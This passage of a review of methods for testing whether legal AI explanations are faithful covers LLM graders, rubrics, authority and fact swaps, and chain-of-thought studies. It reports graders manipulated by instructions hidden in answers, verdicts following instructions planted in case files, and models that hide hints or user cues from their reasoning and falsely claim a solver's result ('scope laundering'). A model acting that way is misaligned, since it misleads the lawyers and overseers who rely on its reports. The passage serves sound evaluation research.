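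LEGIT doesn't check citations. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Supreme Court decisions that stand for the same proposition about fraudulent transfers, but any one judgment cites only one or two of them. Comparing an answer's citations with the judgment's would therefore penalise good citations. As a result, an answer could cite a nonexistent case without losing a point.

### How far lawyers agree

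Seven Korean lawyers, in two groups that could not confer, marked answers to 44 of the cases, with 300 issues between them. Lee and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here is the average squared difference between two scores. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the graders agree no more than if their scores had been shuffled among the answers. The two groups reached 0.87, so their disagreement was 13% of the level expected by chance. Researchers usually look for at least 0.67.

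Lawyers often grade the same answer differently. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, where 1 is perfect. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 graders marked each script, and the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

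LEGIT made the lawyers' task much easier. For each issue, they could see the court's conclusion and answered two yes-or-no questions: whether the model had raised the issue and whether it had reached the same conclusion. They did not assess whether the reasoning was persuasive. Half of the score also depends on the final order, which is simple to mark, and squaring the differences gives those five points a lot of weight. The 0.87 is good evidence that lawyers can agree on whether an answer matches the issues and conclusions in a judgment, but weak evidence that they agree on what makes an explanation good.

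*JudgmentBench*, a study Nagl also reviews, suggests that lawyers may recognise quality more easily than they can score it. Practising attorneys graded answers that a model had written at three deliberately different levels of quality. Their rankings correlated with the intended order at 0.91 when they compared answers in pairs, but at only 0.15 when they scored them with rubrics. Nagl points out that the three levels differed in every respect at once, while real answers differ in which issues they treat, and rubrics are designed to capture that difference. A preference for one memorandum over another also does little to help a challenger, because it doesn't identify which step of the reasoning to challenge.

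Another problem with taking a rubric from a judgment is that courts are not always unanimous. Under LEGIT's rules, a model that argued well for the four dissenters' position in PAJ's case would lose the points for the correct order and for deciding the main issue. German examination law, by contrast, forbids examiners from marking a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong. Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that had been tested on defensible alternatives.

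### Graders that are too generous

Lee and colleagues paid their lawyers about $187 an hour, which explains why LLMs do most of the grading in this field. On LEGIT, the GPT and Gemini graders agreed with the lawyers at an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74, compared with 0.53 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.20 for Gemma 3 4B. When Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed with the lawyers, it usually gave credit they had refused, both for raising an issue and for deciding it correctly, because it treated similar legal concepts as the same. In PAJ's case, the equivalent mistake would be to credit an answer for discussing whether the notice clause was a condition when the issue was whether the breach was material. Gemini 2.0 Flash also produced the published scores, so lawyers would probably have given GPT-4.1 less than its published 5.71.

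Generous grading can hide a fatal error. Nagl describes a study by Karp and colleagues of the Polish exam for the public-procurement appeals board. An LLM grader, given the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The committee scored them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental mistakes. When a grade is a sum of points, many small successes can outweigh one error that would defeat the argument in court.

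Other AI graders have done better. Lawyers wrote the yes-or-no grading criteria for the 413 questions about American law in *Legal Research Bench*. Models from three providers matched the majority view of three attorneys with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.71 to 0.73. The attorneys agreed with one another at 0.64. This doesn't show that the models grade better than lawyers, because a majority view is more stable than one attorney's opinion. Cope and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 grade 205 student scripts from four American law exams. With the professor's rubric, its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 when it graded more freely. But, as Nagl notes, grades can correlate perfectly even if every one is three points too high. That error wouldn't change a ranking, but it is a serious problem when deciding whether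 an explanation is good enough to rely on.

LLM graders also seem to favour conventional answers. In a study of Thai bar-exam essays, Akarajaradwong and colleagues (2026) examined points that the grading rules didn't cover and on which three examiners disagreed. Of 26 LLM graders, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, although it was defensible. People who challenge a decision are often arguing for the minority reading. LLM graders are also easy to manipulate. According to Nagl's review, instructions hidden in an answer succeeded in 56.9% of attacks on rubric-based graders.

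An LLM grader usually gives reasons for its grade, and those reasons raise the same doubts as any other AI explanation. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of summaries with the same content and changed only the labels that stated which kind of system had written each. The graders first saw false labels and then the true ones, and they changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. Even when a verdict stayed the same under different labels, the explanation for it changed considerably. When the graders had to write down their evidence, with quotations, before scoring, the reversals fell to between 5% and 22%. The summaries were not about law and the models were small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current graders, but requiring evidence first is easy enough to adopt anyway. Nagl recommends a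 legal version in which the grader quotes a passage for every point it awards and a program confirms that the passage exists, though a person still has to decide whether the passage deserves the point.

### Clear answers are easier to produce than correct ones

Some newer rubrics score clarity separately from law. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 649 questions of Chinese law, some from real users and some in the style of the judicial exam. Legal experts wrote 12,337 yes-or-no criteria for the answers, with points for good features and deductions for errors. The criteria are divided into six dimensions. One of them, "Clarity and structure", has 593 criteria and covers organisation, wording and whether the technical level suits the reader. The figures below are percentages of the available points for five of the 18 models, as published in June 2026.

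| Model | Clarity and structure | Reasoning and logic | Legal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 95 | 77 | 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93 | 79 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 | 72 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87 | 66 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86 | 64 | 38 |

Clarity differs by 9 points between the best and worst of these models, while legal accuracy differs by 32. A reader who judges an answer's legal accuracy by its organisation would therefore have little warning about the weaker answers. GPT-5.2's low accuracy may have more to do with Chinese law than with legal reasoning in general. The scores are probably out of date, since all five models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but a repeat of the test should check whether accuracy still varies much more than clarity.

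The grader was another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-27B. Its grades matched those of three legal experts on 79% of the criteria (kappa 0.589), so its grading of a single answer could be quite inaccurate. Chen and colleagues repeated the grading with GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5 and got almost the same ranking, so bias towards Qwen models doesn't explain the result.

One of their examples shows how an answer can be readable and correct but hard to check. Three creditors have claims on the same car: a lender with a registered mortgage, a second lender who holds it as a pledge, and a garage that has kept it because of an unpaid repair bill. The model correctly ranked the garage first, the mortgage second and the pledge third, and explained each step in ordinary language. The answer earned 26 points. It got none on the criteria that required it to cite articles of the Civil Code, or for a structure that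 sets out conclusion, legal basis and application. A lawyer who doubted the ranking would have to find the relevant articles before checking it.

Two other rubrics test traceability more directly. *PLawBench* (2026), also on Chinese law, awards some of its reasoning points only if the steps come in a required order, regardless of the conclusion, so a model that skips to the right result doesn't earn them. This rewards arguments that a reader can follow, but it could penalise a sound argument that takes the steps in another order.

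*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses labels for whether the legal material shown to the model supports its answer. Suppose the material supports the statement that a tenant may end a lease after written notice. If the answer adds that the landlord must pay damages, and nothing in the material supports this, its label drops from "fully supported" to "partially supported". The label applies to the whole answer, so the reader still has to find the unsupported claim. Its name is "faithfulness", in the sense of matching the sources. (Clarity as lay readers rate it is a matter for experiments with those readers.)

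### Highlighted passages that a lawyer could not use

Rationale extraction explains a prediction by marking the passages of the input that most affected it. The model writes no text, so its output can't include a fluent but made-up justification. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tested whether lawyers find the marked passages convincing. They used LEGAL-BERT, a 2020 classifier that outputs only a category, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each case. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.77 out of 1.

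The researchers compared two extraction methods. MaRC (Masked Rationale Creation) searches for short, connected passages that are enough to preserve the prediction when the rest of the text is blanked out, and that weaken it when removed. ISR (Instance-Specific Rationale extraction) tries seven ways of scoring words, including LIME, and for each case keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

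Two measures of faithfulness follow from the same idea. Let p(x) be the classifier's confidence in its prediction when it reads the whole text, p(R) its confidence when it reads only the marked passages R, p(x∖R) its confidence when those passages are missing, and p(0) its confidence when all the text is blank. Then:

- S(R) = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R)), and S(0) is the same with p(0) in place of p(R)
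- Normalised sufficiency = (S(R) − S(0)) / (1 − S(0))
- Normalised comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x∖R)) / (1 − S(0))

Suppose the classifier is 90% confident with the full text, 75% with the marked passages alone, 60% without them and 50% with a blank page. The full text therefore adds 40 points of confidence over the blank page. The marked passages alone add 25 of those points (S(R) is 0.85 and S(0) is 0.60), so normalised sufficiency is 0.25/0.40, or 0.625. Removing the passages from the full text lowers confidence by 30 points, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75.

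MaRC scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.28 and 0.62 for ISR and 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly chosen passages. By these measures, MaRC's passages are fairly faithful, while ISR's are hardly more sufficient than random ones.

A legal expert then read the passages from ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five about fair trials and five about private and family life. The expert judged whether each set of passages supported the finding and whether it was enough to infer the finding. Seven of MaRC's ten sets and nine of ISR's neither supported the finding nor were enough to infer it. Many passages were fragments such as "stated that, based", or stopped just before the important fact. A second expert had marked the same cases by hand, choosing whole paragraphs that kept the story in order. Those selections were shorter in total than MaRC's but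 far more sufficient.

This result may mean that LEGAL-BERT responded to fragments no lawyer would accept as reasons, in which case the highlighting accurately shows bad reasoning. Or the measures may be unreliable, because a mostly blank document looks nothing like the cases used to train the classifier. Namazov and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. They also removed the highest-ranked words, retrained the classifier and measured how much worse it became, and ISR did better than MaRC on this test.

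A lawyer grading an explanation can judge whether a passage justifies an outcome, but not whether it caused the model's prediction. The same limit applies to a memorandum with a perfect LEGIT score, so some audits replace the legal authority with another and run the model again.

The study used ten cases, one grader and an old classifier, so it can't establish how often highlighting fails, and it provides no evidence about how current language models reason. It does show that an explanation can score well on faithfulness and still not be usable by a lawyer. LLM graders were not an adequate substitute for the expert in this study. The best of three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with the expert on sufficiency at a kappa of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71).

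### Checking the logic with a solver

Whether a conclusion follows from the stated reasons can be graded without depending on anyone's generosity. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. A language model first translates the premise P and the statement H into formal logic. H follows from P if P and "not H" cannot both be true, and P contradicts H if P and H cannot both be true. Otherwise, the result is neutral.

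One could argue that Hanover need not pay because PAJ had to give notice as soon as practicable and gave it late. A solver would return "neutral" for this argument, because both premises can be true while Hanover still has to pay. The conclusion follows only with another premise, such as "any breach of the notice clause ends the cover". PAJ attacked that premise, and the Texas Supreme Court rejected it. A fluent memorandum could easily leave it out, and a human grader who shared the assumption might not notice the omission.

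Wang and colleagues used clauses from real non-disclosure agreements, which earlier annotators had labelled by ordinary legal interpretation. When they relabelled 400 examples by the strict definition, 71 moved from "follows" to "neutral" and only 14 moved the other way. One clause allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Strictly, this does not limit the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement, although it seems to, because the agreement may not state the purpose of the disclosure. Two annotators using the strict definition still disagreed on 19% of labels, mostly about whether a conclusion needed an unstated assumption.

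A solver that returned "neutral" for half of a contract would frustrate lawyers. Wang and colleagues therefore propose that the solver also find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would make the conclusion follow, and ask the lawyer to accept or reject them. Anyone challenging the conclusion would then have a short list of assumptions to dispute. They have not yet tested this approach with lawyers.

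The weak point is the translation into logic. When the models translated and the Z3 solver decided, the result was right in 74.5% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 42% to 60% for GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 8B. One translation of a clause about returning materials added permissions and continuing obligations that are not in the clause. Z3's conclusions then follow logically from invented premises, and few lawyers can read the formulas well enough to notice.

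Wang and colleagues also told the models to run the Z3 solver on the formulas and report its result. The models often reported that a statement followed, or was contradicted, when Z3 had returned neutral. This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B (28.6% after excluding invalid inputs). Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", because informal reasoning passes for a formal proof. Yet these answers were more accurate than Z3's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 83.0% of the time. A lawyer grading only the answers would have preferred the models' version, and only running Z3 separately revealed that the models' account of how they reached their answers was false.

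## Tests that change the legal authority or the facts

Running a model again with one part of its input changed gives some evidence of whether its stated reasons produced the answer. Suppose a model writes a memorandum that finds for PAJ and gives *Hernandez* as the reason. If *Hernandez* affected the answer, the answer should change when a tester replaces it with a decision that supports the other side. Something the memorandum never mentions, such as which side's lawyer was asking, may also have affected the answer, in which case changing it will change the answer.

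An explanation can therefore fail by naming something that made no difference or by leaving out something that did. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines faithfulness by comparing the concepts an explanation presents as influential with those that actually influenced the answer.

Both kinds of test need a control, because a model's answer may change just because the wording changed. *LexFlip* (2026), a test of software that compares legal texts, swaps the French word "doit" (must) for "peut" (may), which turns a duty into an option. A reaction to that edit is weak evidence that the software detected the change in meaning unless the tester also tries a rewording that keeps the meaning. *LexFlip* still lacks such a control.

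### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Tests of this kind began outside law. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in 2023 Turpin and colleagues put biased cues into prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them in the chain of thought. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

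Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement of the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Most lawyers see only the final answer, so the lower figure is closer to what they would encounter.

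In 2026, Dhoot ran a similar test on 11 commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using science questions that each model could usually answer. Some hints stated a wrong answer, while others encoded it in a calculation. For example, a hint might number the letters A = 0, B = 1 and so on, and give the answer as the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which corresponds to C.

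All 11 models followed simple hints without mentioning them more often than they chose the same wrong answer without a hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 38 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI does not release GPT-5.5's raw reasoning, so part of its figure may come from summaries that left out the hint. When using the hint required a calculation, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that followed the hint wrote out the calculation. That is reassuring about influences that take work to exploit, but a model can be influenced by knowing which side is asking without doing any such work.

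Legal questions also differ from science questions in that both answers may be defensible. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, used questions of that sort, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each input revealed the user's leanings, either in a plain summary or through raw material such as emails. The cue came either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned. The main measure combines two rates:

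silent adoption = f × (1 − v)

Here f is the share of answers that take the side the cue favours, and v is the share of those answers whose chain of thought records a decision to tailor the answer. If half the answers take that side and 60% of those record the decision, leaving 40% that do not, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or one answer in five.

Gema and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models in August 2026, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. For every model, silent adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. Legal software often feeds a client's file to the model through tools, so an email that shows who is asking may well arrive by the route where silent adoption is more common. An instruction to attribute all information to its source narrowed the difference for seven models, but for four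 of those mainly by raising silent adoption of cues in the user's message.

Reading the transcripts helped only moderately in spotting tailored answers. GPT-5.6 Luna, acting as a monitor, scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the cue came through a tool, giving the monitor the chain of thought as well made no detectable difference to its score.

Some of the silent adoption could be coincidence. Each scenario appears with cues for both sides, so a model that always took the same side would match the cue half the time. Across the four conditions, 43% to 58% of answers matched. Gema and colleagues reduce this risk by counting only cases in which the model took no firm side when given no cue.

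The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on the grader. In a separate paper, Young (2026) applied three automatic graders to the same 10,276 chains of thought, and the overall rates spanned 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, agreement between graders fell as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that a chain of thought compresses a complicated process, so leaving out a hint can make it incomplete without making it false. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed a hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. This is a fair defence of the models, but it doesn't help a policyholder much if the chain omits the influence that would justify a complaint.

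### Replacing the authority

Legal explanations nearly always name an authority, so that is an obvious thing for testers to change. An authority swap replaces the authority and keeps the facts fixed. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) used this test in October 2026 on seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or 2025.

In their illustration, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. The model has to decide whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. It then receives the same facts with a question about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. The model finds a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3, so its verdict changes with the authority, as it should. A typical answer names the article in its opening sentence.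 If the model had found a violation both times, each answer would still have named the right article, and a reader who saw only one answer could not have known that the article made no difference.

The four datasets define "authority" differently:

- ECHR contains cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the swap replaces the treaty article.
- SCOTUS contains US Supreme Court opinions. The model decides whether a case belongs to an area of law, such as criminal procedure, and the swap replaces the area. This is an authority only in a loose sense.
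- ContractNLI contains non-disclosure agreements. The model decides whether the contract imposes an obligation, and the swap replaces the obligation.
- CaseHOLD contains excerpts from US decisions with the holding blanked out. The model picks the holding from five options, and the swap replaces only the name of the cited precedent, with "Doe v. Roe".

Each comparison used 30 cases. The models were prompted to name the authority they relied on, and they named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of answers. Swap sensitivity, the share of cases in which the answer changed after the swap, was much lower. The table shows this percentage for the main pair of authorities in each dataset.

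| Model | ECHR | SCOTUS | ContractNLI | CaseHOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7 | 60.0 | 43.3 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.0 | 30.0 | 48.3 | 5.6 |
| Legal-Δ-14B | 33.3 | 70.0 | 43.3 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.0 | 76.7 | not run | not run |

Neither model size nor legal training made a consistent difference. The 70-billion-parameter model had the highest score on SCOTUS but an ordinary score on ECHR. Legal-Δ-14B, which was trained specifically for legal reasoning, showed the same pattern, although Sadhu and colleagues had to reconstruct it on a substitute base model. They also found that when an instruction was planted in the case file, most verdicts followed it.

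### What a perfect model would score

For these percentages, 100% is the right target only in cases where the two correct answers differ. If a contract contains neither of two obligations, for example, the correct answer is "no" both times, so the model should not change its verdict.

In ContractNLI they differ in 12 of the 30 cases. A model that read every contract perfectly would change its verdict in only those 12, or 40%. The models changed their verdicts in 43.3% to 50% of all 30 cases, which is slightly too often. In the 12 cases that required a change, they changed 50% to 66.7% of their verdicts. Qwen3-8B, for example, changed 13 verdicts: eight of the 12 that should have changed and five of the 18 that should not have.

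Even on those 12 cases, a low score does not prove that a model ignored the clause, because it may have read the clause and misjudged it. Suppose a model is right with probability a under each clause, and its errors are independent. Its verdict changes if it is right both times or wrong both times:

probability of a change = a² + (1 − a)²

With a = 0.75, the formula gives 0.5625 + 0.0625, or about 63%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The models answered 57.7% to 76.7% of the ContractNLI questions correctly, for which the formula predicts changes in 51% to 64% of cases. Sadhu and colleagues observed almost exactly this, so ordinary inaccuracy could explain the whole ContractNLI result.

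It does not explain the ECHR result as easily. For that test, Sadhu and colleagues drew a fresh sample of cases in which the Court had found a violation of exactly one of the two articles, so changing the article should have changed every verdict. The five models changed their verdicts in 21.4% to 53.3% of cases. Qwen3-8B had been right in 88.9% of the cases it answered in the original sample. At that accuracy, it would have changed its verdict in about 80% of the new cases, but it did so in 48.1%. Its accuracy may have been lower on the new cases or under Article 3. If not, the article affected its verdicts less than it should have.

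Some of the verdict changes were noise. When Sadhu and colleagues reworded the ECHR question without altering the article or the facts, 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts changed. Replacing the article with a placeholder that has no legal standing changed 10.0% to 51.7% of verdicts. This second control is hard to interpret because nobody can violate an article that does not exist, so a model that had found a violation of Article 8 should change its verdict.

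With 30 cases per comparison, the individual scores in the table are also too imprecise to be a basis for choosing between models. Qwen3-14B's 31.0% on ECHR has a 95% interval from 13.8% to 48.3%. Of the 15 pairs of models on ECHR, only two differ significantly, and neither difference remains significant after correcting for the 15 comparisons. On the 12 ContractNLI cases, a score of eight is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 90%.

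### Changing the authority without changing the question

Replacing Article 8 with Article 3 changes both what the model has to decide and the law it has to apply. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the two. A lawyer in PAJ's position would want a narrower test of whether the answer to one question ("must Hanover pay?") depends on *Hernandez*.

CaseHOLD comes closest, because only the precedent's name changes while the question and the five options stay the same. Few answers changed, but that may be appropriate. If an excerpt describes what the court decided in *Hernandez* and a tester changes the name to "Doe v. Roe", the description still identifies the same holding, and a good lawyer would also choose it. The test therefore cannot show whether a model ignored the citation or the citation was redundant. The samples are small here too. Qwen3-8B changed none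 of its 18 usable answers, which is still consistent with a true rate of change of up to about 15%.

A cleaner swap would use two rules that answer the same question differently. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), which tests whether models know successive versions of Chinese law, has suitable material. Legally trained annotators selected 100 pairs of old and new provisions on the same issue. For instance, the earlier Succession Law lets the descendants of a child who has died inherit in that child's place, and the Civil Code extends this to the children of a brother or sister who has died. On identical facts, a niece's claim could succeed under the Code and fail under the old law, so a model that applies the provision it is given would have to change its answer.

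A model can also be too sensitive to swaps. A model that found against PAJ because the prompt wrongly described *Cutaia* as the controlling case would pass a swap test but give bad advice. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports that Molfetta and colleagues found that models relied too readily on false legal sources that looked authoritative, and that larger models seemed more susceptible. A tester therefore has to decide in advance whether the model should follow the substituted authority or object to it.

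### Dating the model's decision

Sadhu and colleagues also tried to find out when each model made up its mind. For every token, a model computes a long list of numbers known as a hidden state. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, takes the hidden state h from partway through the text and applies the model's own last step to it:

P = softmax(W · LN(h))

LN rescales the numbers, W turns them into a score for each possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Doing this at the end of each sentence shows whether the model would be more likely to say "yes" or "no" if it had to answer at that point. ECHR verdicts are several tokens long, so the researchers sorted the 200 most likely next tokens into words that suggest a violation and words that suggest no violation.

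A sentence counts as leaning towards an answer if that answer's score is at least 1.5 times the runner-up's. The model counts as having decided at the first sentence after which the leaning never changes. If five sentences are labelled "no", "unclear", "yes", "yes" and "yes", the model decided at the third.

No model decided before it had named the authority, but this is not reassuring because the method could not have shown anything else. The models normally name the authority in their opening sentence, as the prompt requires, and the first measurement comes only at the end of that sentence. Sadhu and colleagues concede that the result may be an artefact.

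They also counted how often the reasoning named the authority again after the decision was fixed. On ECHR, this ranged from 20% for Legal-Δ-14B to 70% for Qwen3-14B. This rate had little to do with whether the authority affected the verdict. On SCOTUS, for example, Llama-3.3-70B had the highest swap sensitivity of any model, 76.7%, but named the area of law again in only 10% of cases. A lawyer therefore can't rely on repeated references to a statute as a sign that it affected the verdict.

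The dates are unreliable for any single case. A correction for uneven word lists moved the date in eight of Qwen3-8B's 30 ECHR cases, though the share of cases in which the model named the article again after deciding stayed at 53.3%. The method also only reads the hidden states. Altering them would test more directly whether the authority drives the verdict, but Sadhu and colleagues leave that to later work.

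### Changing the facts

A test that changes the facts can keep the legal question the same, since one rule can govern both versions of a case. To test *JPO* (2026), a method of training models to predict criminal judgments, legal collaborators changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. They then counted how often the model's cited article, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law requires.

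*JPO* trains its model on reasons that another model, the teacher, wrote after seeing the judgment. By default, the teacher started from the judgment and argued backwards. When the prompt required the teacher to reason forwards from the facts, the trained model responded to the changed facts markedly more often.

FACET, which Venkateshwar Reddy Jambula published on the research site SSRN in 2026, tests a model's explanation as well as its answer. According to Sadhu and colleagues, it alters the facts of US tort cases and checks whether the factors that the model credits for its answer change accordingly. Moderately canonical factors did, but highly canonical ones did not. One possible reason is that a model lists the textbook factors whatever the facts are, as a student might write "duty, breach, causation, damage" before reading the question. If so, a professional challenging a legal explanation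 should put the least trust in its most familiar factors as a guide to what influenced the model's answer.

The most direct test is to remove the reasons the model gave. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) does this with models that decide whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. The researchers edited patients' records so that the stated grounds for rejection no longer applied. GPT-4.1 reversed its decision in 65.0% of the valid cases and GPT-5 in 59.5%. In the remaining cases, the model may have had another ground that it did not mention, as in Arunkumar's housing example, or the stated grounds may never have mattered, and in either case the explanation would mislead a rejected patient.

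*Time as Structure* (2026) moves the dates in court judgments and works out from the statute when the result should change. A system that follows the statute changes its answer exactly once as the date moves. An early version changed only the main date, so a judgment might give one date for a dismissal while the dates of the letters about it implied another. Models that read the text directly answered without pointing out the contradiction. Repairing the texts raised two such models' scores from 59.0% to 64.6% and from 58.8% to 60.2%, so part of their apparent weakness had come from the test. The method needs a rule with a sharp boundary. It would not work for PAJ's notice, because nobody could compute the day on which the notice stopped being "as soon as practicable".

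Edits can also give the answer away, letting a model pass by noticing a stock phrase. *PROSE* (2026), which rewrites the facts of criminal cases so that the charge no longer holds, therefore bans phrases such as "not guilty" from the new text. If the change introduces self-defence, the new version has to build it from the original people and order of events.

A complete test also includes changes that should make no difference. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) tests both kinds of change on legal cases and finds that existing models can confuse similar statutes. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) swaps details such as an applicant's name or university in 3,000 short decision problems from ten fields. GLM-5 changed its decision in only 1.1% of these. GPT-5.2 changed its decisions more often on problems built from real criminal records than on those built from invented ones, which is a reason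 to test on real files.

A model's stated reasons can completely hide such an influence. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person's race from white to Black and marital status from never married to divorced, but kept the occupation the same, the prediction reversed. They chose this example because it was especially misleading, and they argue that models' explanations generally help people predict what the models will do. Because the researchers changed two details at once, the example can't show which one reversed the prediction. A lawyer building a discrimination claim would have to run the model again, changing only race.

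## Studies of whether the written reasoning is the real working

Changing the facts or the authority shows what an answer depends on, but not whether the model needed its chain of thought to get there. A model might discuss *Hernandez* and *Cutaia* at length in its chain even though it would have given the same answer without one. Researchers test this by cutting or editing the chain to see whether the answer changes, or by reading the model's internal activity to find out when the answer became fixed.

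Most of these experiments use maths, science and general-knowledge questions, whose answers a program can check. Sadhu and colleagues took internal readings during their authority swaps and knew of no earlier work that had done this for legal reasoning.

### Cutting the reasoning short

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues interrupted models partway through a chain of thought and asked for the answer at once. If a model gives the same answer after half the chain as after the whole chain, the second half probably did not determine the answer. They also edited the chains, and the results varied a lot with the kind of edit.

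Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, make the cut after every sentence:

1. The model writes its full chain of n sentences and answers.
2. The researchers keep only the first i sentences, mark the reasoning as finished and add words such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
3. They record the model's new answer and its confidence in it, pᵢ.
4. They repeat this for every i from 0 (no reasoning) to n (all of it).

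The "commitment boundary" is the sentence that raises the model's confidence in its answer the most. Suppose a model has to choose which of five holdings a precedent stands for. Its confidence is 0.30 before any reasoning, and 0.32, 0.35, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.94 after each of the five sentences that follow. The third sentence is the commitment boundary, because it produces the largest rise, 0.53. A lawyer looking for the weak point should read the first three sentences closely, because the last two barely changed the model's confidence.

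Scalena and colleagues tested three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B) on maths, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. Gemma's answer often settled after only 13% to 23% of the written reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b's after 43% to 68%. The answer usually settled abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b's maths reasoning, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Later sentences often expressed doubt or rechecked the result, but the answer stayed the same. A sentence like "Wait, did the delay harm Hanover?" may therefore look like a genuine second thought when the answer has already settled.

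Editing the reasoning gave a similar result. The researchers changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains, each by between 1 and 5. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changed numbers came before the boundary, and in 95% when they came after it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The later text therefore has some effect, since the heavier edits to it changed more than a quarter of the answers. One possible reason is that the model copies its final figure from a late sentence that restates it.

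Scalena and colleagues studied only chains of reasoning that made a difference. They discarded questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The results therefore can't show how often a whole chain is unnecessary, but they do show that even a chain the model needed can end with a long stretch it didn't need.

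The text before the boundary was more informative. Some chains abandoned one or more confident guesses. These chains were more than twice as long as the others (688 tokens compared with 306 for gpt-oss-20b on maths problems), and separate runs on the same problem mostly passed through the same guesses. An abandoned guess could be very useful to a professional challenging the reasoning. If a chain first applies *Cutaia* and then rejects it, the reader learns the main alternative and why it was dismissed.

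### Editing a checklist

Nobody can say exactly how an edit to free-text reasoning should change the answer. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by making the model fill in a structured form before it decides. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the form into a decision, so each edit to the form has one correct result.

A form for PAJ's claim might have two entries: "Was the notice late? Yes" and "Did the delay harm Hanover? No". The rule is to refuse the claim only if both answers are yes. If a lawyer changes the second answer to "Yes", the model should refuse the claim. If it still finds for PAJ, the form did not control the decision.

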